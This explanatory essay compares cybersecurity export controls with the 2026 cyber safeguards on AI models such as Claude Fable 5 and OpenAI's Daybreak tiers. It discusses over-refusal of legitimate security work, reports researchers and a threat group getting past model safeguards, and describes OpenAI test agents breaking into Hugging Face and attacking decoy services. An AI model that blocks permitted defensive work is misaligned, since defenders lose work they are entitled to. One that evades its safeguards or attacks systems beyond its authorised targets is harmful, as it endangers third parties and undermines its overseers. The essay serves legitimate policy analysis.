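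The European duty to report also depends on what exporters find out. A company that asks few questions may have little to report, whereas the American "reason to know" standard makes it riskier not to ask. In October 2024, the European Commission published guidelines that tried to clarify how much checking it expects, but they aren't legally binding, as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* notes. While the Commission was preparing them, the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE warned in its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023) that the guidance shouldn't stop exporters from reaching independent and timely decisions.

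### Did the revision work?

The revision removed the clearest threats to research. By its own count, BIS received almost 300 comments on its 2015 draft but only 12 on the 2021 rule. The drop suggests that the new exclusions and ACE met the main objections, though people also have less reason to comment on a rule that a government has already adopted.

Some of the 12 commenters wanted wider exclusions. One pointed out that researchers often share information about vulnerabilities without trying to repair a particular flaw, and another wanted the exclusions to cover exchanges that prevent future incidents. BIS kept the definitions, replying that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or the names of vulnerable products, was never subject to export controls. That resolves the concern for a list of vulnerable routers, but not for a private discussion of how to defeat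 a phone's protections, which can still need a licence.

Another commenter warned that companies would have to check whether bug hunters worked for a foreign government before talking to them. BIS agreed that some companies would, but kept the requirement so that governments of concern couldn't obtain listed items through intermediaries. Such checks are easier for large companies than for small open-source projects.

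Lawyers were less enthusiastic about ACE than BIS was. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes a complex series of limitations for nearly 40 countries, including China. BIS estimated that ACE would cover about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories and that only 50 would need a licence application. Both views can be right, because most exports may qualify even though the exporter has to investigate the recipient to be sure.

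BIS expected 170 extra applications a year, including 120 for existing categories. At 29.6 minutes per application and $30 an hour, it put the annual cost at $2,520. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered another figure. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in the form and leaves out the work of deciding whether one is needed, which probably costs more. The figures are also forecasts, so they don't show how many licences BIS later granted or refused.

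The evidence on spyware is less encouraging. Hinck points out that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the 2013 controls. Spyware companies also overtook government espionage groups in Google's 2025 count of zero-days linked to known attackers. The count doesn't measure sales, but the industry could still obtain new flaws and deliver attacks twelve years after the controls began.

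The spyware market might have grown faster without the controls, so its growth doesn't show that they had no effect. But the controls are limited, because a government may approve a sale to a foreign buyer it considers an ally, and Wassenaar can't force its members to enforce the list. The 2017 changes were meant to protect defenders, so there was no reason to expect them to shrink the market.

Britain and France have since tried to deal with the buyers of commercial hacking tools as well as the sellers. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks about these tools between governments, companies and civil society. In April 2025 the talks produced a code of practice for how governments regulate, buy and use them. The code is voluntary, so a government that wants to spy on its critics can decline to join or ignore it.

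Between 2013 and 2022, governments kept the technical definition but made the outcome depend more on the people involved. In explaining whether training qualifies for an exclusion, BIS tells exporters to consider who will receive it, why, and what they will do with it, as well as what they will receive.

### How far the comparison with AI services goes

Anthropic's rule has the same basic structure as the revised controls. It starts with a technical category, binaries, and then exempts professionals Anthropic has vetted. The history of the export controls gives some reason to expect that the exemptions will matter more in practice than the category. An exemption can also leave out part of the job it was meant to protect, as the 2017 exclusions did by covering information but not tools.

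The comparison is weaker on knowledge and honesty. An exporter usually has a contract, a named customer and time to make enquiries, and can face penalties for breaking the law. An AI company often has to decide within seconds whether to help a stranger who offers only a sentence in a chat as evidence of good intentions. Someone who lies to get help may lose an account. A condition such as "reason to know" is therefore much harder to apply to a single request, though a company can learn more from an account's history.

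Export controls also apply to what leaves the country, and usually not to published material, while Anthropic's rule applies to what a user brings to the model. Anthropic blocks the search for flaws even in a program that millions of customers have downloaded, because it is withholding the model's work rather than the program. American export law generally doesn't control services. According to BIS's FAQs, a specialist who runs penetration-testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States isn't exporting the software. Those answers date from 2022, well before export controls interrupted the release of Fable 5.

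Researchers who misread an export rule may abandon lawful work without asking whether it's allowed, as the student did when he cut material from his dissertation. A user whom Opus 5 blocks, by contrast, finds out at once and can try another tool, but Anthropic has made the decision for them. Most of the harm from blocking a harmless request falls on others, so Anthropic may be slow to notice it.

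The biggest practical difference is speed. Governments took more than eight years to get from the 2013 definition to the final American rule, and every Wassenaar state had to agree to the new text. Anthropic began allowing vulnerability finding in source code about three weeks after it published the categories for Fable 5. Acting this quickly lets an AI company correct a bad definition before it does much harm, but the company can withdraw a good definition just as quickly. BIS had to publish its reasons and reply to its critics, while users of Claude had to guess from an edited help page whether a permission still existed.

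## What happened when AI safeguards and export controls met in 2026?

American export controls don't generally apply to services, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Fable 5. Researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards that Anthropic relied on when it judged the model safe to release. Security professionals objected to the order, and many of them had already objected to the safeguards.

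### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and admitted in its announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". SC Media collected some of the first complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote on X that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, told TechCrunch that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger a block.

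Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, said in SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had reported about 5% false positives, but that his own tests produced far more. Everyday terms such as CVE, the standard label for a catalogued flaw, often sent his questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Both observations can be right, because most users seldom ask about security, so the average can be low even if a specialist is interrupted often.

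Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards worked. In a public contest, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to get past them and succeeded on only two fairly simple tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. Within about two days it extended this to some multi-step work, though it never completed a long attack. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguard would stop every attempt.

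### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The method led Fable 5 to review code it had first declined to review. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury secretary, and that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

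Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice, in a 1 p.m. call, to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had earlier approved the release, while a source close to it told Axios only that the government had not objected.

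The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

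### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce didn't publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce cited two legal powers:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
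- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The order covered people from countries well outside the scope of the first power, including Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. License Exception ACE, which BIS wrote for hacking tools, lets most private recipients in allied countries receive them without a licence.

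Under the second power, the Act requires the government to consult between agencies and give public notice before it names an emerging technology. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce whether it had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

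Whether export controls cover a foreigner's access to an AI model inside the United States depends partly on a distinction between source code and compiled code. An engineer in California who gives a foreign colleague controlled source code makes a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, but handing over only the compiled program doesn't count as one. Harvard Law Review uses this distinction to argue against Commerce. The rules don't treat handing over the compiled program as a release of the technology, even though a determined colleague could work back from it towards the source code. Commerce might argue that access to a model is a release because of distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. But distillation, like working back from a compiled program, is only a possible and laborious way to extract the technology.

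The comparison weakens if distillation is cheap and works well, because access to a model would then reveal more than a compiled program does. This export rule is stricter about source code, which shows how a product works, while Anthropic is stricter about binaries because of who it thinks is likely to ask for help with them.

No court ruled on these questions before Commerce withdrew the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal.

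### What did Amazon's report show?

Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard but concluded that they had reached only the safety margin, not anything dangerous. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

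Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, so an outside opinion mattered. Anthropic showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions and now runs Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris calls the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

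Moussouris also says the test material was open-source code with known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. The report therefore couldn't show whether someone who got past the safeguards could find the difficult, unknown flaws that had made Mythos famous. It was poor evidence of a national security threat, though it couldn't rule one out.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". The signers considered Mythos-class models good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable Daybreak. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who shared her concerns had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of what working defenders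 thought of the models than of what the researchers had found.

The government gave no public explanation at the time, so what is known of its reasons comes mainly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. This argument doesn't depend on how serious the flaws described in the report were. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself was unwilling to offer to the public without strong safeguards, and the British institute's results made it reasonable to worry that one gap in those safeguards might lead to another.

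An official also told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. This is one answer to the signatories' question about Daybreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for treating the finding as an isolated case instead of repairing the safeguard or pausing access.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, later examined both the original safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department might have decided differently had it waited for their results.

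Amazon said little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. That suggests officials approached Amazon, but Axios's sources say Amazon called them. The shutdown also hurt Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, though some people wondered about Amazon's motives. Amazon then reviewed the evidence with Anthropic and joined it in drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses.

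### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5. This order makes sense if the government trusted the people on its list more than the classifiers. Like ACE, the new arrangement depended on who would receive the technology.

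Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's commentary, counts 18 days offline. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The word "approve" is striking because Anthropic had already released the model.

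Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. The stricter classifier was meant to stop behaviour that Anthropic described as routine defensive work. On 24 July, six weeks after the order, Anthropic began letting every Opus 5 user find vulnerabilities in source code with the model.

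Moussouris had predicted that this kind of fix would slow defenders down. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that every American developer now has a reason to adopt oversensitive safeguards, to avoid being the next company the government singles out. There was already some sign of such pressure on 26 June, when, according to Mayer Brown, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

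### What researchers object to

Some blocks seem inconsistent even to a user who accepts the policy. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in their own project. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and the safeguards then interrupted the work. Anthropic's published rules allow finding and fixing flaws in source code, so this was probably a mistaken block or part of the safety margin. The engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt public exploits to work against the same product, which is closer to the exploit writing that Anthropic intends to block.

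*Defensive Refusal Bias* measured another kind of inconsistency, using 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending networks. Language models refused requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They were also more likely to refuse requests that said the work was authorised. The study looked at models' own refusals, so its figures can't be applied directly to Anthropic's classifiers. But a classifier trained on examples can also learn to react to vocabulary, which would explain Khera's trouble with the term CVE.

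A wrong refusal is more disruptive when a security team relies on a model for its daily work. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named after the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, advises organisations to record how often their models refuse and to plan for it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs complained to SecurityWeek that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus but passed security questions to Opus 4.8. He said the even older Opus 4.6 did complex offensive work for him with no cyber classifier.

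Many critics expect such blocks to drive people towards open-weight models. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers have little reason to use a closed model whose owner watches for abuse. They can take an open-weight model only a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, because there are far more defenders than attackers and defenders can check software before they release it.

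Some evidence suggests that attackers can do without the newest model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model with a more sophisticated harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Saxe's claim is still too sweeping to describe all attackers, since Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a single year. Less skilled attackers may prefer a service that works immediately, even if they risk losing the account.

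Defenders may find the move harder because, as Cisco Talos points out, most security teams can't afford the computers and staff to run a leading model themselves. Neither Talos's advice nor Saxe's argument shows how many defenders have switched.

Verification has also drawn objections. The engineer who blogs as techtipsy looked into applying for an exemption and listed the drawbacks: a wait of several working days, a request for an identity document, the loss of any special arrangement on data retention, and the chance of being refused. For a company with valuable source code, the data condition may matter most. Even without an exemption, Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it says is necessary to study bypasses. Etay Maor of Cato Networks warned that companies in regulated industries should check whether their legal obligations allow this.

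### Strict first, looser later

Some of the same critics thought it reasonable to start with tight safeguards, and Khera expected them to improve over time. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could tune them. Moussouris wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or to add heavily to computing costs.

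The case for this approach is that a company can unblock a harmless request later, but it can't take back an exploit that somebody has already used. It also doesn't know at launch how people will misuse a new model. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) adds that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they rarely do, because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. A model can give people these abilities without that training.

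Even imperfect safeguards can stop many of those people. Maor compares them to speed bumps, which deter opportunists but not patient, well-funded attackers. Sophie Cunningham, quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats*, thinks companies need shared standards for safeguards but describes the effort to keep attackers out as "a bit of a whack-a-mole".

Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a developer ships a flaw that a model would have found in June and an attacker finds it in July. Anthropic loosened its safeguards with Opus 5 but chose wider margins again for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If each stronger model launches with strict safeguards, defenders without vetted access will always have to wait for full use of the newest one. Starting strict is easiest to defend when the company measures how many requests it blocks by mistake and commits to a date for reviewing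 those blocks.

### Which objections are new since 2015?

Moussouris took part in both disputes, which may be one reason they sound alike. But they are alike mostly because defenders still need to study attacks.

| Objection | Export controls in 2015 | AI safeguards in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence uses the same techniques as attack | The definition covered tools that test software by generating exploits | Blocks interrupt code repair and other defensive work |
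| Permission comes too late | Incident responders couldn't wait for licences | Vetting takes several working days |
| Small organisations suffer most | Independent researchers had no export lawyers | Many teams will never qualify for the least restricted models |
| Attackers can go elsewhere | More prominent in the encryption disputes of the 1990s | Open-weight and foreign models are close behind |
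| Similar requests get different answers | Critics disputed the meaning of a published text | Users can't inspect the classifier that decides |
| Users pay for a better product and get a worse one | Not an issue | Blocked questions go to an older model |
| The provider keeps sensitive data | Applicants might have to show officials their source code | Anthropic stores customers' exchanges for 30 days |

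In 2026 American researchers were describing blocks they had run into that day, whereas in 2015 they had been objecting to a draft that never took effect. The 2026 complaints leave little doubt that the safeguards stopped harmless work, though complaints on social media can't show how much.

Moussouris draws a stronger lesson from the 1990s, when export controls led American companies to ship browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. She concludes that over-controlling dual-use technology only weakens one's own side. The parallel is closest for fixing flaws, since a developer who gets a worse answer from an AI may ship worse software. It is less close for writing exploits, because refusing to write one doesn't make the target more vulnerable, whereas weak encryption exposed everyone who used it.

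Critics also had less chance to influence the government than in 2015, when BIS invited comments on its draft. The 2026 order took effect on the day Anthropic received it, and the public read its terms only because a news organisation obtained the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged Commerce to disclose what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models were likely to have the same weakness.

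## What can a policy use besides the type of file?

The order of June 2026 was based on people's nationality, while Anthropic's rule depends on the type of file. AI companies use four other criteria to decide which security work a model may do: who the user is, what they want done, whose software it is, and how much the model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

| Criterion | What the company can observe | What it can't observe | Main cost |
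|---|---|---|---|
| User | Identity papers, business records, past behaviour | What a real professional will do with the answer | Delay, loss of privacy, exclusion of people who work alone |
| Action | The request and the model's output | The purpose, and what happens after the conversation | Defenders struggle to prove that a flaw is serious |
| Target | The user's statement that they own the software or may test it | Whether the statement is true | Trouble for researchers whom the maker hasn't invited |
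| Uplift | How other models do on tests | Which flaws a search will turn up | Constant retesting, and a limit that users can't predict |

### Who the user is

Since October 2026 Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
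| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team applicants must show much more. A testing firm can offer a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw or an accreditation from an industry body. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. All Red Team applicants must also state that they run background checks and control their testers' devices.

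An independent bug hunter therefore can't get help with exploits from Anthropic, however good their record. They could register a company and publish a flaw under its name, which might satisfy much of the written criteria without making them any more trustworthy. Consultants need a second approval to use their access for clients, because the first covers only internal work.

Nationality matters less than it did in June. Anthropic lists no excluded nationalities for the programme and accepts passports and national identity cards. But applicants need a paid plan, which excludes researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic also reviews every Specialized application together with the US government, and a team that tests a Brazilian power grid may not want to describe its work to US officials.

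OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Daybreak Blue tier removes the outer filters from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive work that includes finding vulnerabilities, while the Daybreak Red tier offers models trained for security research. Individuals can apply for either, so OpenAI's upper tier is more open to lone researchers than Anthropic's. Since September, individual users have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key.

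The Red tier allows far more attack work than the Blue tier. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as combining exploits and getting around login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. Blue access makes little difference to someone who wants an exploit, because OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse.

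OpenAI has been less consistent about binaries. In May it promised all approved defenders fewer refusals on binary reverse engineering. On a later help page, it grouped reverse engineering with exploit development and red teaming as higher-risk work for which defenders may need the specialised model.

OpenAI and Google have also used vetting to decide who gets a new model first. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a select group of Red customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks. Google gave vetted defenders priority when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, but this doesn't show how its models respond when an unvetted user submits a binary.

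O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that this kind of vetting helps companies that can afford the compliance work, but not the volunteers who maintain the open-source code in their products. The criticism fits the top tiers better than the lower ones. Anthropic says open-source maintainers can get Defense Access, and Riley reports that OpenAI is extending GPT-6 Astra, its general model, to individual researchers through Blue.

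An identity check confirms who someone is but not what they plan to do. One member of the Changsha group that searched firmware with Claude had interned at a security company, so might have been able to write a convincing application. The check still deters some people, because anyone who has handed over a passport is easier to ban and trace.

A company can also judge users by how they behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, and that OpenAI monitors more of their activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to adjust its limits in this way. This approach doesn't restrict honest users unless the company misjudges them, but it can't help with an attacker's first request from a new account.

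### What the user wants done

Anthropic intends to block its general models from writing malware and exploits, whatever type of file the user supplies. Similarly, the default version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews code and writes patches but won't create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The same limit applies to a developer with source code and an auditor with a binary, so nobody has to decide what counts as a binary.

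The hard cases fall between finding a flaw and using it. In an example OpenAI published in May, a user asked for a working demonstration of a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a practice server to run it on. When the user then asked to run it against a live address, GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

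The demonstration is the hardest step to classify. Without one, a software maker has only a suspected vulnerability, perhaps one of hundreds. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and found that about 91% were real. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119, which Anthropic attributed to a shortage of people. Automatic demonstrations would get through that backlog much faster, but some would need little more work to become exploits.

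How close a demonstration of a vulnerability comes to a working exploit depends on what it proves, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in Defense Access and exploit development in Red Team Access. It doesn't specify in its descriptions of the tiers how strong a proof can be before validation becomes exploit development, so a researcher may discover the limit only when a request is blocked.

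Anthropic's tests suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are overlapping but distinct skills, since Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. A company that allows help with finding flaws can therefore still hinder some attackers by blocking help with exploits, because some can find a flaw but not exploit it. O'Shei disagrees, writing that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it. If so, the company would gain nothing from the block.

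### Whose software it is

OpenAI limits the use of trusted access to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic's standard approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as bug bounty work and privately reporting flaws to makers.

Whether a user has permission to test a system comes closest to what matters legally, but companies can verify very little of it. When an in-house red team applies, Anthropic asks it to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but doesn't ask for evidence before each test. In May OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

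Ownership is easier to check for some targets than others. A company could ask a user who claims to own a website to put a code on one of its pages, as search engines do. This wouldn't work for a firmware file, because the maker and its customers have identical copies. Ownership of source code is only slightly easier to check, since anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account.

Anthropic has tried to rely less on this kind of proof by limiting what the user gets back. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service for enterprise customers. Mythos 5 searches "code you own" and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't give the model other instructions, such as a request for an exploit. This is a sensible way to offer a powerful model to a developer, but it works less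 well if the code belongs to somebody else, because a list of flaws in another company's product is useful to an attacker who can write exploits.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley describes a test that surrounds a difficult task with easily hacked services that the model must leave alone. With no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. An honest tester is now much less likely to hit a stranger's server by accident. But the user still chooses the targets, so a criminal can name a victim's system.

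### What the model adds

Anthropic tried to block Fable 5 from searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. It reasoned that if many models can find a flaw, defenders gain when Fable finds and fixes it too, whereas a flaw that only Fable can find would be valuable to anyone who got past the safeguards. In principle this is the best of the criteria, because it is based on what a block would prevent, but to apply it a company has to know what other models can find.

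A study by the company Echo suggests how hard that is. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects with the same tools. The three models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats and false alarms.

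| Found by | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model only | 100 | 83% |
| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

Anthropic's test, read literally, would count most of these issues as high uplift for whichever model found them. That can't be right, because only GLM-5.3 found some of them, and anyone can download that model and it cost $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos. An issue that only one model reports may be hard to find, or the other models may have looked elsewhere.

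Echo, a software supply chain company, has an interest in results that make any single model look insufficient. Its co-founder concludes that customers need several models, as well as continuous validation and repair. Echo hasn't named the projects because their makers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

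The study may also understate what the models could find, which is what Anthropic's test concerns, because it measures only what they did find. Suppose a widely available model notices a certain flaw in one search out of ten. The model would probably miss it in a single comparison, and the flaw would seem to be one that only the stronger model can find. But in 20 independent searches, the model would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding it at least once. At GLM's price, 20 searches would cost about $440.

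Repeated tests show this kind of variation. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, each model had eight attempts at finding a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. One open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-plus, pointed to the right function every time but named it as the main problem only once. Some differences between models are more consistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced an OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that Mythos Preview's discoveries don't necessarily show that earlier models would have failed.

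Even a well-measured limit would soon be out of date. According to SC Media UK, the security company Semgrep found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, with a plain prompt, beat Claude Code at spotting one common error, in which a program doesn't check whether a user may see a particular record. Once an open-weight model can do a task well, blocking it on a closed model protects few people, and nobody can recall the copies of the open-weight model. Each time this happens, the limit has to move to harder flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive abilities become widely available.

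Closed models may still offer more uplift than open-weight ones on binaries. In the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, every leading closed model found more flaws than any open-weight one. In Echo's study of source code, by contrast, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was a useful competitor to Mythos. A company that judged only by uplift could therefore reasonably be stricter about binaries for now. That would be a sounder argument for Anthropic's rule than the claim about who searches binaries, because outsiders can test it, but it would no longer hold once open-weight models catch up.

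### A router with no source code

A researcher working alone in Kenya owns a popular home router. She has downloaded its firmware from the maker's website and wants to know whether a stranger on the internet could take over the router. The maker publishes no source code and has no bug bounty. She has reported flaws to other makers and plans to report any she finds in this one.

| Criterion | What it reveals about her request | Likely result |
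|---|---|---|
| Type of file | The firmware is mostly binary | Blocked by default under Anthropic's rule |
| User | She is a real person with a record of reporting flaws | Can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and either OpenAI tier |
| Action | She wants a search, then proof | Search and validation probably allowed after vetting, exploit writing not allowed on the lower tiers |
| Target | She owns the router but didn't write its software | Depends on how the company defines permission |
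| Uplift | Nobody knows until the search is over | No answer in advance |

Defense Access would probably let her search the firmware. Anthropic's description of the tier doesn't mention firmware or binaries, but the tier is open to individual researchers and bug hunters, and according to the Opus 5 system card, vetted professionals can get exemptions from the block.

Permission is less clear. Anthropic covers independent bug bounty work and disclosure "within the program's rules", but this maker has no programme. OpenAI accepts systems that the user owns, which seems to include the router on her desk. If she had downloaded the firmware for a model she didn't own, she would have neither ownership nor permission, although the file and its flaws would be the same.

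How much uplift Claude gives depends on what is in the firmware. If the maker left in an old open-source component with a published flaw, an ordinary scanner may find it, and Claude would add little. A new flaw in the maker's own code could be one that few other models would find. She can't tell the company which kind of flaw it will be, and a new one matters most to the router's owners.

Now suppose that UNC2814, the group that told Gemini it was a security auditor, sends the same firmware with the same request. The file, the action and the possible uplift are identical, and the group can claim to own the router or may really have bought one. Only a check on the user could tell the two requests apart, and only if the company verifies who the user is instead of trusting what they say about themselves.

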